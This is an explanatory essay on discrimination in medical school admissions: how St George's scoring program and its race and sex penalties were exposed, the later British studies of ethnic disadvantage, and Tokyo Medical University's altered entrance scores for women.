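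A comparison like this would prove very little about a human assessor. Someone who reads the same form twice may remember it, or may simply be in a worse mood the second time. Researchers who study human selectors therefore need many forms and many readings before they can separate prejudice from accident. A fixed program gives the same score every time for the same entries. Collier changed only two entries, so everything else on the form contributed equally to both scores and cancels out when one is subtracted from the other:

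37 − 19 = 18 = the combined effect of sex and ethnic origin

Only a typing mistake or a fault in the program could otherwise explain the 18 points. Every applicant's form went through the same program, so if the score was a simple sum, every woman whom the school classed as non-Caucasian had 18 points more than a Caucasian man with the same record.

Evans tested the working system during real selection, so nobody could prepare a less biased version to show Collier. The two scores fell on opposite sides of the cut-off, which showed that the penalty could keep someone from getting an interview.

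The test also suited the Race Relations Act's requirement to compare like with like. Real applicants differ in grades, schools and interests, but Collier's test removed those differences by using the same applicant for both sides of the comparison.

Staff could expose the program's bias without understanding its code, despite what West had said. They needed someone who could operate the program and was willing to show it to a colleague. Evans did so two years after his manager had told him to keep quiet.

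### What the test left unknown

Collier would have learned much more from two additional entries. The table includes them, based on the penalties of 15 and three points that IEEE Spectrum reported and assuming that the two penalties are added together.

| | Caucasian | Non-Caucasian |
|---|---|---|
| Male | 19 (observed) | 34 (expected) |
| Female | 22 (expected) | 37 (observed) |

With all four scores, Collier could have measured each penalty separately and checked whether the program marked down women from ethnic minorities by more than the two penalties combined. Instead, he relied on Evans, who told him that the program weighed much more heavily against non-Caucasian applicants than against women. That fits the figures in the table. The extra entries might also have narrowed the range for the cut-off, which the two observed scores place only between 19 and 37.

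The test could not show how many people had lost an interview. The 18 extra points changed the result only for applicants who would otherwise have qualified by fewer than 18 points. Counting them required every applicant's score, which only the school had. The estimate of up to 60 applicants a year became public after the CRE's investigation.

Geoffrey Franglen happened to come into the room while Collier was there, and Collier told him that the program was illegal and had to stop immediately. Franglen replied that it "used to be worse", which implies that earlier applicants had faced larger penalties, or penalties on more items. The two scores from 1986 could not show what the program had done in 1982, and neither could any other test of the version then in use.

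Collier changed nothing else on the form, so he learned nothing about other items that might have served as proxies for race or class. He also could not tell from the screen who had chosen or approved the penalties.

### The report to the CRE

Collier took his discovery to Aggrey Burke, with whom he had recently published the study of surnames at London medical schools. They decided that the school had broken the law and that keeping silent would condone it. The next day they wrote to the CRE. They sent a copy to the Equal Opportunities Commission, which dealt with sex discrimination, and delivered another to West, so the school had little chance to settle the matter quietly.

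The sources differ by a few weeks at most on the date of the report. Collier places both the discovery and the letter in November 1986, or on 1 December at the latest. According to the BMJ editorial, he and Burke informed the CRE in December. Both could be right, since a letter posted at the end of November might have arrived in December.

The Race Relations Act let the CRE hold formal investigations, in which it could require people to supply information and produce documents. But in 1984 the House of Lords ruled, in a case about the company Prestige, that the CRE could investigate a named organisation only if it already suspected unlawful acts.

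The surname study would have given little reason to suspect St George's in particular, because the school had more students with non-European names than most of its rivals. Collier's two scores were much stronger evidence. An investigation could then obtain what he could not, including the school's records and an explanation from the people responsible.

IEEE Spectrum argues that discrimination was rampant in British universities, and that St George's was caught only because it had put its biases into a program. The argument is persuasive as far as proof is concerned, because a penalty written into a program is easier to prove than a selector's habitual bias.

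It is less persuasive about how the bias was discovered. Before anyone could prove the bias, someone who objected to it had to get near the program. Evans was near the program for years but could not stop it, and Collier asked the dean about it but could not get an answer.

### The finding and the recommendations

The CRE announced its finding in February 1988. The BMJ editorial describes it as racial and sexual discrimination, while Collier writes only of "systematic racial discrimination". His version fits the CRE's legal role better, because the Race Relations Act did not cover sex. The investigation also produced evidence about women, including the three-point penalty that IEEE Spectrum reported, so the BMJ may have combined the legal finding with that evidence.

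According to the editorial, the CRE criticised staff at St George's because many did not know what the program contained, and those who did know failed to report the bias. The second criticism is hard to reconcile with Collier's account of Evans, who did report it, at least to his manager. The editorial does not name the staff. The CRE may have meant more senior people, or that nobody told an outside body.

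The CRE addressed its recommendations to other schools as well as St George's. It said that everyone involved in selection should find out what any program they use contains. It also said that schools should train selectors to recognise the risk of discrimination, and that no single person should have sole responsibility for any stage of selection. Finally, it wanted a question on racial origin on the UCCA form.

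Sharing responsibility was sensible, because one member of staff had written the program and it handled an entire stage of selection. But the school already had a committee to check Franglen's work, and that committee had approved the program, so adding a second person helps only if that person is prepared to object.

The duty to find out has a similar weakness, because staff can carry it out only if someone else has a duty to answer them. Collier had tried, but his four letters brought only one unhelpful reply.

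Under the editorial's recommendations, Evans would still have had no one to tell but his manager. The recommendations also do not include a regular test like the one Collier ran. The school could have repeated that test before every admissions round at almost no cost, and any committee member could have made the required change of two entries.

### What the school had to do

The CRE decided against serving a non-discrimination notice, a formal order that would have required the school to stop discriminating and tell the CRE what it had changed. If the school had discriminated again within five years of the notice taking effect, the CRE could have asked a court for an injunction. The BMJ editorial does not explain the decision, but reports that St George's cooperated fully and took steps to prevent a recurrence. It warned that another incident of this kind might lead to a prosecution.

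By March 1988 the school was trying to contact people who might have suffered, and it had offered places to three applicants it had previously rejected. Applicants may have lost far more offers than that. Up to 60 a year may have missed interviews, or 240 over four years. About 70% of the school's interviews usually led to offers, so 240 interviews would have produced about 168.

That is a high estimate, because it starts from the top of the range for lost interviews, and applicants near the cut-off may have done worse than average at interview. The school may also have made more offers after the editorial appeared. The delay in discovering the bias limited what any remedy could achieve, and a late offer could do little for most of those affected. An applicant whom the program rejected in 1982 but who trained at another medical school could have qualified as a doctor by 1988. Those who had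 given up on medicine would have had to leave another career to accept.

Collier recalls that, after the first backlash, fair-minded colleagues began to rebuild the school and adopted the measures that the inquiry demanded.

### The cost to Collier and Burke

Collier writes that most of his colleagues vilified and ostracised him. They told him he had brought the school into disrepute and that his actions would damage its finances and reputation. Some predicted that poor-quality students from ethnic minorities would now overrun the school. He also heard that he had lost any chance of becoming a professor. If he remembers the prediction about students correctly, the attitudes that Franglen's program had copied were still common among the staff.

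In the BMJ in 1999, Collier had already described being ostracised and becoming "invisible", so these memories do not depend only on what he wrote in 2020. City St George's quotes him as saying that when he and Burke wrote to the CRE, Burke warned him about his position as a white colleague exposing discrimination. Collier explains that Burke expected white staff to see Collier as a traitor to their "tribe", while Burke, who had never belonged to it, would escape the worst. Collier thought the period had probably been harder for him than for Burke.

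Newspaper accounts sympathetic to Burke do not make this distinction. Gulliver (2020), in *Roots of racism in a hallowed profession*, writes that the profession's leading bodies ostracised Burke "for some years", and Collier as well. The Camden New Journal's *‘Thank you, Dr Burke’, the health service’s first black psychiatrist* also says the medical establishment ostracised both men. Collier was describing the behaviour of colleagues at St George's, while Gulliver was describing the wider profession, so Burke may have had an easier time at the school but not elsewhere.

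They also disagree about what provoked the hostility. Gulliver attributes it to the surname study, while Collier describes the reaction to the letter about the program. The Camden New Journal merges the two, crediting the study with exposing the St George's algorithm, although Collier and Burke published the study before they knew what the program did. The study had accused several other schools, whereas the letter accused their own employer, so the letter may well have caused more trouble at St George's.

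The Race Relations Act prohibited employers from penalising staff for alleging racial discrimination, but it would have been difficult to use against colleagues who stopped speaking to someone or a promotions committee that could always give another reason for its decision. Collier does not mention making a claim. He became a professor in 1998, twelve years after the discovery, and later received a public apology. He does not record what happened to Evans, who had less standing than either lecturer and had been the first to object.

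Collier wrote his 2020 account because he thought the school had forgotten the case, which its Black History Month programmes had never mentioned. City St George's has since described the report made to the CRE in its tribute to Burke, and listed a public event with Collier for October 2026, titled *Algorithms and Accountability – Lessons from 1985*.

### How long discovery took

The accounts give only the year the program came into full use and the year of Evans's warning, so most of the intervals are shown as ranges. The table takes 1982 as the first year of use and rounds intervals to the nearest month.

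| Interval | Shortest | Longest |
|---|---|---|
| First use (1982) to Evans's warning (1984) | 1 year 1 month | 2 years 11 months |
| Evans's warning to Collier's test (November 1986) | 1 year 11 months | 2 years 10 months |
| Collier's test to the CRE's finding (February 1988) | 1 year 3 months | 1 year 3 months |
| First use to Collier's test | 3 years 11 months | 4 years 10 months |
| First use to the CRE's finding | 5 years 2 months | 6 years 1 month |

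Between 40% and 72% of the time from first use to Collier's test came after Evans, who ran the program, had warned the school of his concerns. At the estimated rate of up to 60 applicants a year, about 120 people could have lost an interview in two further rounds of selection after his warning.

The CRE's 15 months came after the discovery. Applicants may have continued to suffer during those months, but accounts conflict on when the school stopped using the program. Collier writes that the school used it for four years, and the AI Incident Database's *St George's Hospital Medical School* page dates its use from 1982 to 1986. At least one later account dates its removal to 1988.

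The earlier date seems more likely, because continuing to use the program during the CRE's investigation would have been a serious risk for the school. But Evans was still processing forms with it in November 1986, presumably for entry in 1987, so the school would have had to change its method partway through a round. Collier records his demand that the program stop immediately, but not when it stopped. If the school kept it until 1988, at least one more round of applicants faced the same penalties.

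The AI Incident Database also dates the incident to 5 March 1998. The BMJ published its editorial on 5 March 1988, so the 1998 date is probably a mistyped publication date. Anyone who took 1998 as the year of discovery would calculate a delay of 16 years.

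## Ethnic monitoring and the studies it made possible, 1988 to 1998

The government took up the CRE's proposal for a question on racial origin within weeks. On 8 March 1988 the Department of Education and Science began consulting on ethnic statistics for students. It also asked UCCA to consider monitoring university applicants, according to a ministerial answer in Hansard (1988), the official record of Parliament. UCCA agreed, and in April 1989 a minister told MPs that the question would be on the forms for entry in autumn 1990 (Hansard, 1989). UCCA began collecting the answers in autumn 1989. St George's had stopped using its program by then, so there were never any official figures on the ethnic origin of the applicants the program screened.

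UCCA asked applicants about their ethnicity, but it was to pass the answers to the universities' statistical record only for students who enrolled, according to another ministerial answer in Hansard (1989). That record would have had the same flaw as Collier and Burke's count of surnames, because it would have left out everyone the universities had rejected.

Outsiders needed the medical schools' cooperation to get data on rejected applicants. For *Acceptance into medical school and racial discrimination*, a study of applicants for 1992, Esmail, Nelson and colleagues (1995) got permission from the deans of all the medical schools in the United Kingdom. The schools decided to publish the data only in 1998, nine years after UCCA first asked applicants about their ethnicity.

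### The disadvantage in 1986 and 1991

Without waiting for UCCA, McManus and Richards followed a second group of applicants to St Mary's, for entry in 1986, this time using the applicants' own descriptions of their ethnic origin. Non-white applicants were again less likely to get in than white applicants with similar qualifications. Lower scores for interests and community service had fully accounted for the gap in the 1981 data, but McManus, Richards and Maitlis (1989) reported in *Prospective study of the disadvantage of people from ethnic minority groups* that they accounted for only part of it in the 1986 data.

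The next study, by McManus and colleagues, was much larger and covered all 6,901 people who applied to at least one of five English medical schools for entry in 1991. Applicants could name five universities, so the researchers could follow them to all 28 British medical schools. The sample included 68% of home applicants to medicine. The main results cover the 5,553 British nationals, because quotas often limited the admission of foreign students.

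The researchers tested thirty possible predictors of success and kept the eight that mattered most, including ethnic origin. After allowing for the other seven, they found that ethnic minority applicants were 1.46 times less likely to be accepted, with a 95% interval of 1.19 to 1.74.

This figure is an odds ratio, which is easy to misread. The odds of acceptance are the chance of getting in divided by the chance of not getting in:

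odds = p / (1 − p)

A white applicant with a 50% chance has odds of 1. A similar applicant from an ethnic minority would have odds of 1/1.46, or 0.68, which is a 41% chance (interval 36% to 46%). The 1986 study found an odds ratio of 2.7, which would give the minority applicant a 27% chance. The disadvantage therefore seems to have shrunk, although the two studies did not adjust for exactly the same factors.

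The study also found that many of these applicants were disadvantaged at the offer stage. Most people applied before sitting their A-levels, so selectors relied on teachers' predictions of their grades. These predictions were equally accurate for white and non-white applicants, yet non-white applicants were less likely to receive an offer than white applicants with the same predicted grades. Selectors therefore had no good statistical reason to trust the predictions less when the applicant was not white.

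### Why surnames mattered

The most discussed result was that ethnic origin had no measurable effect on acceptance once the analysis included surname. Selectors might notice several differences between ethnic minority and white applicants, so McManus and colleagues compared ethnic origin with five other items: a non-European surname, the birthplaces of the applicant, the parents and the grandparents, and whether the applicant had learned English after the age of three. Only surname improved on the prediction from ethnic origin alone. Applicants with non-European surnames had odds of acceptance 1.68 times lower than others (1.25 to 2.27). With surname included, the odds ratio for ethnic origin was 0.99 (0.74 to 1.33).

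Selectors could see applicants' surnames, which have no bearing on a person's ability to practise medicine. The researchers concluded that selectors were using these names to identify ethnic minority applicants and discriminate against them.

In his 1998 report, McManus tested the rival explanation that ethnic minority applicants were weaker in some unmeasured way, such as motivation. He argued that if so, some ethnic groups should do worse than others, ethnic origin should predict rejection better than surname does, and the disadvantage should appear at every school. He found none of these patterns in the 1991 data.

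The argument about schools is the weakest of the three. Applicants with non-European surnames were at a significant disadvantage at 12 of the 28 schools, far more than expected by chance. But they also did worse at 15 of the other 16, where the differences were too small or uncertain to count individually. If surnames made no difference at those 16 schools, a result this lopsided would occur about once in 4,000 times. The disadvantage was probably widespread and varied in size. An unmeasured weakness in these applicants might produce the same pattern if schools gave it different weight.

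The similarity between ethnic groups is also inconclusive. Only about 3% of applicants were black, so the study could have missed a fairly large difference between black and Asian applicants. In the larger 1996 and 1997 data, the odds of getting an offer were 3.8 times lower for black African applicants than for white applicants, and 2.7 times lower for Indian applicants. Chance alone is unlikely to explain the difference between black African and Indian applicants.

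The comparison of surname with ethnic origin is much stronger. It depends on people whose names did not match their origin, such as black applicants with English surnames. They did about as well as similar white applicants, as we would expect if selectors were reacting to names. But there were probably few such people, and the interval for ethnic origin is wide enough to include a modest disadvantage. They may also have differed from other ethnic minority applicants in what they or their teachers wrote about them, such as their interests, which the analysis did not include. The surname result made discrimination the most likely explanation, but the study did not test what selectors would do if they could not see the name.

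### Hiding the names at Leeds

Leeds medical school tested anonymous shortlisting on applicants for entry in 1998. *Difficulties with anonymous shortlisting of medical school applications* (Lumb and Vail, 2000) describes how two admissions tutors independently gave each of 2,047 forms a score out of 20. One tutor saw the whole form, and the other saw a copy on which a clerk had blacked out the name, country of birth, email address and signature. Neither version showed the applicant's ethnic origin.

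Applicants with non-European names did not score higher when their names were hidden, although they should have if tutors were marking people down for their names. Their average total was 27 to 28 out of 40, against 29.2 for applicants with European names, and hiding the names did not narrow the gap.

Hiding names was also difficult, because a name could appear up to 15 times on one form. Even with names hidden, one tutor correctly identified nearly half of the ethnic minority applicants, mostly from descriptions of cultural activities or from exam passes in Asian languages. But these identifications do not explain the result. For the 398 applicants with non-European names whose background the tutor did not spot, hiding the name made no more difference than it did for applicants with European names.

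The tutors knew about the study, so they may have taken extra care to be fair on the forms that showed names. Lumb, who was in charge of admissions, was one of the three tutors who scored the forms. The result covers one school several years after the 1991 study, so it does not refute that study's findings about other schools.

It does weaken the case for anonymous forms as a general remedy, which McManus and colleagues had recommended. Leeds was one of the schools where ethnic minority applicants had a clear disadvantage in 1996 and 1997. If names were not the reason, the cause may have been the criteria themselves. Tutors awarded half the points for insight into a medical career and for activities outside school. Unless the school could justify those criteria, the problem may have been indirect discrimination, which hiding names would not fix.

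### Invented applicants and real arrests

Researchers without access to records could invent applicants instead. Aneez Esmail and Sam Everington, both doctors, did this in a paired test of hospital recruitment that they published in 1993. They wrote equivalent CVs for junior hospital posts, put an English name on one of each pair and an Asian name on the other, and applied for 23 posts. Sanders, Raju and Emmanuel (2025), in *Beyond unconscious bias*, give the results:

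| | English name shortlisted | English name not shortlisted |
|---|---|---|
| Asian name shortlisted | 6 | 0 |
| Asian name not shortlisted | 6 | 11 |

The hospitals shortlisted 12 of the English names and six of the Asian ones. The 17 posts where both applicants got the same result reveal nothing about the effect of the name, so the statistical test depends on the other six. If names made no difference, either applicant would be equally likely to be the one shortlisted, and the chance of all six posts going the same way would be

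2 × (1/2)⁶ = 1/32 ≈ 0.03

This is good evidence from a very small experiment, but it is fragile. One more post that shortlisted only the Asian name would have raised the p-value to 0.125, which most researchers would not count as significant.

The researchers wrote the CVs used in the test, so unmeasured differences in grades or motivation could not explain the result, as they might have in the admissions studies. A version for medical school applicants would have been difficult, because applications went through UCCA and included a teacher's reference. Researchers now use the same method on language models.

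The method was also risky. Police arrested Esmail and Everington and charged them with making fraudulent applications, the BMJ later reported. *Measuring race equality in the NHS workforce* (Esmail and Everington, 2025) says that the General Medical Council, which regulates British doctors, accused them of professional misconduct. Their 2020 article *The perils of researching racial discrimination* cites a report whose title says that the arrests "halted race bias research". Yet the Department of Health considered using the same method to monitor progress against discrimination, according to their follow-up letter, *Asian doctors are still being discriminated against* (1997).

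David Sanders, who was born in Sri Lanka but has an English surname, was applying for such posts at the time. He writes that after reading the study he removed his middle name and country of birth from his applications. The surname argument depended on applicants like him, and he acted on the same theory.

### Naming the schools

To study medical school admissions, Esmail took the safer route of asking for data. He and his colleagues, who included the Labour MP Dawn Primarolo, published their analysis of the 1992 applicants in the same issue of the BMJ as McManus's study of 6,901 applicants. Unlike McManus and his colleagues, Esmail's group named the schools in its results.

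In *Medical schools 'favour whites'*, published in The Independent, Hall (1995) reported a league table of medical schools with St Andrews at the top, where white students were five times as likely to get in as non-white students. At 11 other schools, white students were two to three times as likely to get a place. The researchers said ten schools "probably do not discriminate". St Mary's came eighth. Its dean, Peter Richards, who also chaired the national council of deans, told the newspaper he thought the discrimination was unconscious.

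Both studies found that ethnic minority applicants did worse overall, but their findings differed on where. The difference probably has several causes. Esmail's group counted acceptances, which depend partly on applicants' own choices, whereas McManus's group used offers when it compared individual schools. McManus's group also classified applicants by surname and allowed for other factors, including how late they applied.

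The treatment of exam grades was probably the most important difference. Esmail and colleagues could divide applicants into only two bands, those with 26 to 30 A-level points and those with 25 or fewer. They acknowledged that grades could vary widely within a band, which can make a fair school look biased. Suppose a school accepts 40% of applicants with 24 points and 10% of those with 18, regardless of ethnic origin. If 60% of its white applicants in the lower band have 24 points, but only 40% of its ethnic minority applicants do, it will accept 28% of the white applicants and 22% of the others, an odds ratio of 1.38.

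Esmail's group found most of the disadvantage in the lower band, where the odds ratio was 2.02, compared with 1.15 in the top band. Some of the difference could come from grades the study had not fully taken into account, a problem that is greatest in the lower band.

Small numbers added to the uncertainty. The estimate for St Andrews, the school at the top of the list, had a 95% interval from 1.12 to 20.53, so the disadvantage there could have been anywhere from slight to enormous. The researchers advised caution, but a newspaper reader who saw a ranking of named schools would have had little idea how uncertain it was.

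### What the schools released in 1998

Further press reports of discrimination led the Council of Heads of Medical Schools to decide in February 1998 to publish its admissions data. It then asked McManus to write a guide to the data, which covered nearly 93,000 applications for entry in 1996 and 1997. Anyone could now check his results or try a different analysis. Researchers including Naylor, an economist at the University of Warwick, did so and also found that ethnic background had a major influence on offers.

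Of all applicants, 59% received at least one offer. After allowing for 20 other factors, McManus found that the odds of an offer were 2.85 times lower for ethnic minority applicants than for white ones. Women's odds overall were 1.56 times higher than men's.

The 1991 figure of 1.46 is for acceptances, adjusted for GCSE grades. It is not directly comparable with the later figure of 2.85, which is for offers and could not be adjusted in the same way because the released files had no GCSE grades. McManus also analysed offers in the 1991 data, adjusting only for A-levels, and found an odds ratio of 2.04 for British nationals. The change of method could therefore explain much of the apparent increase.

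### Guarding against chance results

McManus looked at the effect of 21 factors at 27 schools in each of two years. That made

21 × 27 × 2 = 1,134 tests

With that many tests and the usual threshold of 0.05, more than 50 results would look significant by chance even if no factor had any effect.

He therefore counted an effect only if it appeared in both years. One way to qualify was to pass a threshold of 0.01 each time. Luck alone would produce about 5.67 such results among the 567 tests for one year, but only one in a hundred of those would pass again in the next:

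567 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0567

He also accepted an effect that passed 0.05 in both years if one result was strong enough to make up for the other, for example 0.05 and 0.002. This raises the number of effects expected to meet the rule by chance to about 0.24, still tiny compared with the 150 that met it.

McManus also checked whether the effects pointed in the same direction in both years. Results due to chance should point in opposite directions about half the time. Only two of the 150 did, and he discarded them.

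Ethnic minority applicants had a significant disadvantage at 18 of the 27 schools under this rule. They may also have been disadvantaged at the other nine. At two of these, Aberdeen and Queen's University Belfast, the disadvantage was significant at the 0.05 level in both years but narrowly missed the stricter requirement. McManus warned against dividing schools into two groups, because the size of the disadvantage varied continuously.

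St George's was one of the 18. About a decade after it stopped using its program, ethnic minority applicants still had lower odds of an offer there than white applicants with similar A-levels. The odds did not differ significantly between men and women.

### What the files left out

The two-year rule protects only against chance results. If selectors relied on something the files did not contain, its effect would appear in both years and satisfy the rule. The files lacked GCSE grades, predicted A-level grades, surnames, personal statements, references and any record of interviews.

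McManus partly worked around the missing predictions by looking at people who applied to Scottish schools with only Highers, the main Scottish exams. Scottish applicants usually sat these before they applied, so selectors already knew their results. If reliance on predictions caused the disadvantage, it should have disappeared in this group, but white applicants' odds of an offer were still 1.94 times those of ethnic minority applicants with similar results. There were only 156 ethnic minority applicants in the group, however, and the standard error implies a 95% interval of about 1.09 to 3.44. The comparison also could not allow for personal statements or references.

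Another problem emerged only weeks before publication. McManus had asked for data on British nationals, but the files covered all permanent UK residents, including foreign nationals who were competing for a separate and very limited quota of places. He used his 1991 data to argue that including them had, if anything, made the disadvantage look smaller. But the odds ratio was 2.13 with the foreign nationals and 2.04 without them, which suggests that including them made the disadvantage look slightly larger. The difference is too small to affect his main conclusion.

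Medical schools complained that the missing information made the analysis potentially flawed. McManus replied that GCSE grades and predictions had not changed the main conclusions of the 1991 study, and he doubted that selection had changed much since. His reply is a reasonable defence of the overall finding, but a weaker one of the result for any particular school, which might have relied unusually heavily on one of the missing items.

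### Which list was right?

The new data also made it possible to judge the two earlier lists. The table gives the odds ratios for four schools, with 95% intervals. An odds ratio above 1 means that ethnic minority applicants (in the 1991 row, applicants with non-European surnames) did worse.

| Year of entry and study | Leeds | Manchester | St Andrews | St George's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1991 (McManus and colleagues) | 1.70 (1.19–2.42) | 1.99 (1.35–2.95) | 1.72 (0.38–7.76) | 1.17 (0.78–1.77) |
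| 1992 (Esmail and colleagues) | 1.61 (1.01–2.60) | 0.83 (0.59–1.18) | 3.83 (1.12–20.53) | 1.85 (1.23–2.83) |
| 1996 (McManus) | 1.85 (1.45–2.35) | 1.61 (1.29–2.03) | 2.32 (1.35–3.95) | 1.47 (1.07–2.04) |
| 1997 (McManus) | 2.45 (1.91–3.15) | 1.49 (1.19–1.87) | 3.01 (1.76–5.15) | 1.91 (1.29–2.81) |

The later figures support McManus's group on Manchester and Esmail's group on St Andrews. McManus also compared the results for all 27 schools across the studies. His 1991 results and Esmail's 1992 results had a correlation of about zero, meaning there was almost no relationship between them. McManus's results matched the later years moderately well, while Esmail's matched 1997 but not 1996. McManus called this difference mysterious and suspected that Esmail's conclusions were wrong, though he reserved final judgement.

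A copying error probably explains most of the puzzle. In this comparison, McManus gives Liverpool's odds ratio for 1996 as 3.62, but elsewhere in the report the figure for ethnic origin at Liverpool that year is equivalent to 1.72. The number 3.62 corresponds exactly to Liverpool's result for the disadvantage of people who made fewer than five applications to study medicine, so he probably copied it from the wrong row. He had warned readers that a tight deadline had kept him from double-checking as he usually did.

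Replacing that one number changes the comparison considerably:

| Years compared | Published correlation | With Liverpool corrected |
|---|---|---|
| 1991 and 1992 | −0.03 | −0.03 |
| 1991 and 1996 | 0.46 | 0.56 |
| 1991 and 1997 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 1992 and 1996 | 0.24 | 0.42 |
| 1992 and 1997 | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| 1996 and 1997 | 0.48 | 0.57 |

These are the simple correlations. McManus preferred a version that gave more weight to schools with more precise estimates, and the published values for that version were slightly lower throughout. With the correction, Esmail's results match the later data almost as well as McManus's do. McManus's criticisms of Esmail's method are still valid, but the later data give little reason to prefer one list to the other.

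Even the 1996 and 1997 results, produced by the same method in consecutive years, have a correlation of only 0.57, so a school could move far up or down a league table without changing how it chose its students.

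## How a bribery case exposed altered scores at Tokyo Medical University, 2006 to 2018

From 2006 to 2018, Tokyo Medical University used a computer to lower the scores of women, and of some men who had failed the entrance exam several times, before its selection committee saw the scores. Tokyo Medical wrote its rule to limit the number of women, whereas St George's had arrived at its penalties by copying its selectors' decisions. Tokyo Medical left the rule out of the procedure it published for applicants, and the rule came to light only because prosecutors were investigating the admission of a government official's son.

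### What the formula did to an applicant's mark

Applicants first sat papers in four subjects, worth 400 points in all. Those who passed went on to a second stage, which included an essay, an aptitude test and an interview. Three lawyers investigated the scores for the university in the summer of 2018. Japan's education ministry (MEXT) summarised their findings in a file on medical school admissions, MEXT's *医学部医学科の入学者選抜における公正確保等に係る緊急調査結果と今後の対応（医師の働き方を含む）について* (2018). In that year's second stage, the university multiplied every essay mark, out of 100, by 0.8. It then added a bonus that depended on the applicant's sex and how many years they had spent retaking the exam:

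adjusted mark = 0.8 × essay mark + bonus

The table applies this to an essay that earned 70.

| Applicant | Bonus | Adjusted mark |
|---|---|---|
| Man, first attempt or up to two repeat years | 20 | 76 |
| Man, three repeat years | 10 | 66 |
| Man, four repeat years | 0 | 56 |
| Woman, any number of repeat years | 0 | 56 |

The university multiplied every essay mark by 0.8, then added the full 20-point bonus for men who had failed no more than twice. Women got no bonus, however many times they had applied. A woman therefore needed an essay mark 25 points higher than one of these men to get the same final score. If she got full marks, she ended up with 80, which he reached with 75.

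*Japan medical school confirms altering scores to limit women* (2018), an Associated Press report carried by Arab News, places the 20% cut in the first stage. The ministry's summary places it in the second, which fits the pass rates better. SoraNews24's *Tokyo Medical University accused of dropping women's entrance exam scores 10-20 percent* (2018) gives figures for the February 2018 exam that cover 1,596 men and 1,018 women. The middle row of the table follows from the other two.

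| | Men | Women | Men's rate divided by women's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed the first stage | 18.9% | 14.5% | 1.3 |
| Admitted, of those who passed the first stage | 47% | 20% | 2.3 |
| Admitted, of everyone who sat the exam | 8.8% | 2.9% | 3.0 |

Most of the gap opened in the second stage. If the women who reached it had done as well as the men, about 69 of them would have won places instead of about 30. That estimate assumes the men and women at this stage were equally strong, which the published figures cannot confirm.

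### Where the computer came in

The Japan University Accreditation Association (JUAA), which checks universities against national standards, reconstructed the process in *東京医科大学に対する2017（平成29）年度大学評価結果（判定）の変更について* (2019). After the first stage, a computer added up the marks and ranked the applicants. Staff in the academic affairs office then raised particular applicants' scores on the orders of the university's chair and president. They did this for 13 applicants in 2017 and for six in 2018, one of whom was the official's son.

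For the second stage, somebody had programmed the computer in advance to adjust scores by sex and repeat years, so it altered everyone's mark in the same run without any such orders. In both stages, the selection committee received the scores only after the changes.

A clerk with a calculator could have done everything the program did. It was effective because only the academic affairs office handled the score data, and JUAA criticised the committee for failing to check whether selection was fair. The secrecy may have begun before the formula was introduced. The lawyers found that at some point after 1996 the professors who approved the list of successful applicants stopped seeing the scores, and committee members decided among themselves who would pass.

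### From a favour to a newspaper report

Prosecutors charged a senior education ministry official with accepting help with admission to the university as a bribe. The lawyers found that one of the university's leaders had probably asked the official for advice on a ministry grant application, and had learned that the official's son would be sitting the exam. In return, the university leader added 10 points to the son's first-stage score. Most men received a bonus twice that size for their sex, but on a different exam paper.

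The lawyers began work on 5 July 2018. On 2 August the newspaper Yomiuri Shimbun reported that the university had been altering women's scores, a practice discovered during the bribery inquiry. A university spokesman said the school had asked a law firm that morning to look into the matter, according to BusinessWorld's *Tokyo med school altered test scores to keep women out*. The lawyers had already been working for four weeks, so the university presumably widened an existing inquiry. On 7 August the lawyers confirmed the report, and the university apologised.

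Press reports said the university altered scores because women tend to leave medicine after starting families, which would leave hospitals short of staff. Yamaguchi of the Associated Press, citing the Yomiuri, reported that the manipulation began around 2011, after women made up 38% of successful applicants in 2010. Rappler reported that the aim was to hold women to about 30% of students.

The adjustments turned out to have started before 2011. The lawyers traced them to the 2006 exam at the latest, and an independent committee later found that the university had introduced the system that year. If the 2006 exam also took place in February, discovery took about 12 and a half years, or 13 rounds of admissions, compared with about seven and a half years if the practice had started in 2011. Both periods end at the first public report, because the leaders who could have ended the practice earlier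 were responsible for it.

### What pass rates could have shown

JUAA's account mentions no member of staff who objected, and nobody outside who had pointed to the university's pass rates. The rates would have been a poor guide anyway. After the exposure, the ministry collected figures from all 81 medical schools for 2013 to 2018, covering every route of entry. Tokyo Medical's results were erratic:

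| Year of entry | Men who passed | Women who passed | Men's rate divided by women's | Same ratio, all medical schools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 6.70% | 7.06% | 0.95 | 1.17 |
| 2014 | 8.29% | 5.54% | 1.50 | 1.21 |
| 2015 | 5.82% | 6.08% | 0.96 | 1.17 |
| 2016 | 5.90% | 4.64% | 1.27 | 1.19 |
| 2017 | 5.28% | 5.67% | 0.93 | 1.12 |
| 2018 | 9.04% | 2.91% | 3.11 | 1.22 |

Women passed at a higher rate than men in three of the six years, even though the university was adjusting scores throughout. Pooled over 2013 to 2017, men's pass rate was 1.11 times women's, compared with 1.17 for all medical schools combined. Anyone using these figures before 2018 to choose a school to investigate would have had reason to look at other schools first.

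There are several possible explanations. The bonus may have been smaller before 2018, the only year for which the formula is known in detail. Women may have been the stronger applicants in some years, with the penalty cancelling out their lead. The published formula also applied only to the general exam, and some women entered by other routes. Pass rates alone cannot distinguish between these explanations because they do not show how well each group did in the exam.

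In 2018, however, the gap between men and women was more than seven times its standard error, so chance is very unlikely to explain it. Among 19-year-olds, 87 of 728 men passed (12%), compared with nine of 467 women (2%). An analyst with these numbers in the spring of 2018 would have had good reason to ask the university to explain them, but would have been only a few months ahead of the newspapers.

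St Marianna University School of Medicine, near Tokyo, shows the same weakness. An independent committee found that the school's selectors gave uniformly lower scores to women and repeat applicants between 2016 and 2018, according to Unseen Japan's *Another Japanese Medical School Changed Women's Scores*. Yet in 2016 women passed at a higher rate than men, 9.6% against 8.0%.

Pass rates were a better sign of bias where the gap between men and women was large and persistent. At Juntendo University in Tokyo, men's pass rate was at least 1.5 times women's in each of the six years, and the ratio for the whole period was 1.67, the highest in the country. Juntendo was under suspicion by October 2018.

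### The survey of other medical schools

The ministry sent its questionnaire on 10 August 2018 and gave universities two weeks to answer. It asked whether they hid names, sex and age from the people marking, whether they had ever treated applicants differently by sex or age, and whether they had told applicants about this. Any university where men passed at a higher rate had to explain the difference for each year.

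Self-reporting revealed little at first. On 4 September the ministry announced that no university had reported giving special points to particular applicants. It presumably meant universities other than Tokyo Medical, whose lawyers had described that practice a month earlier. The ministry planned further questions and visits before reaching its conclusions.

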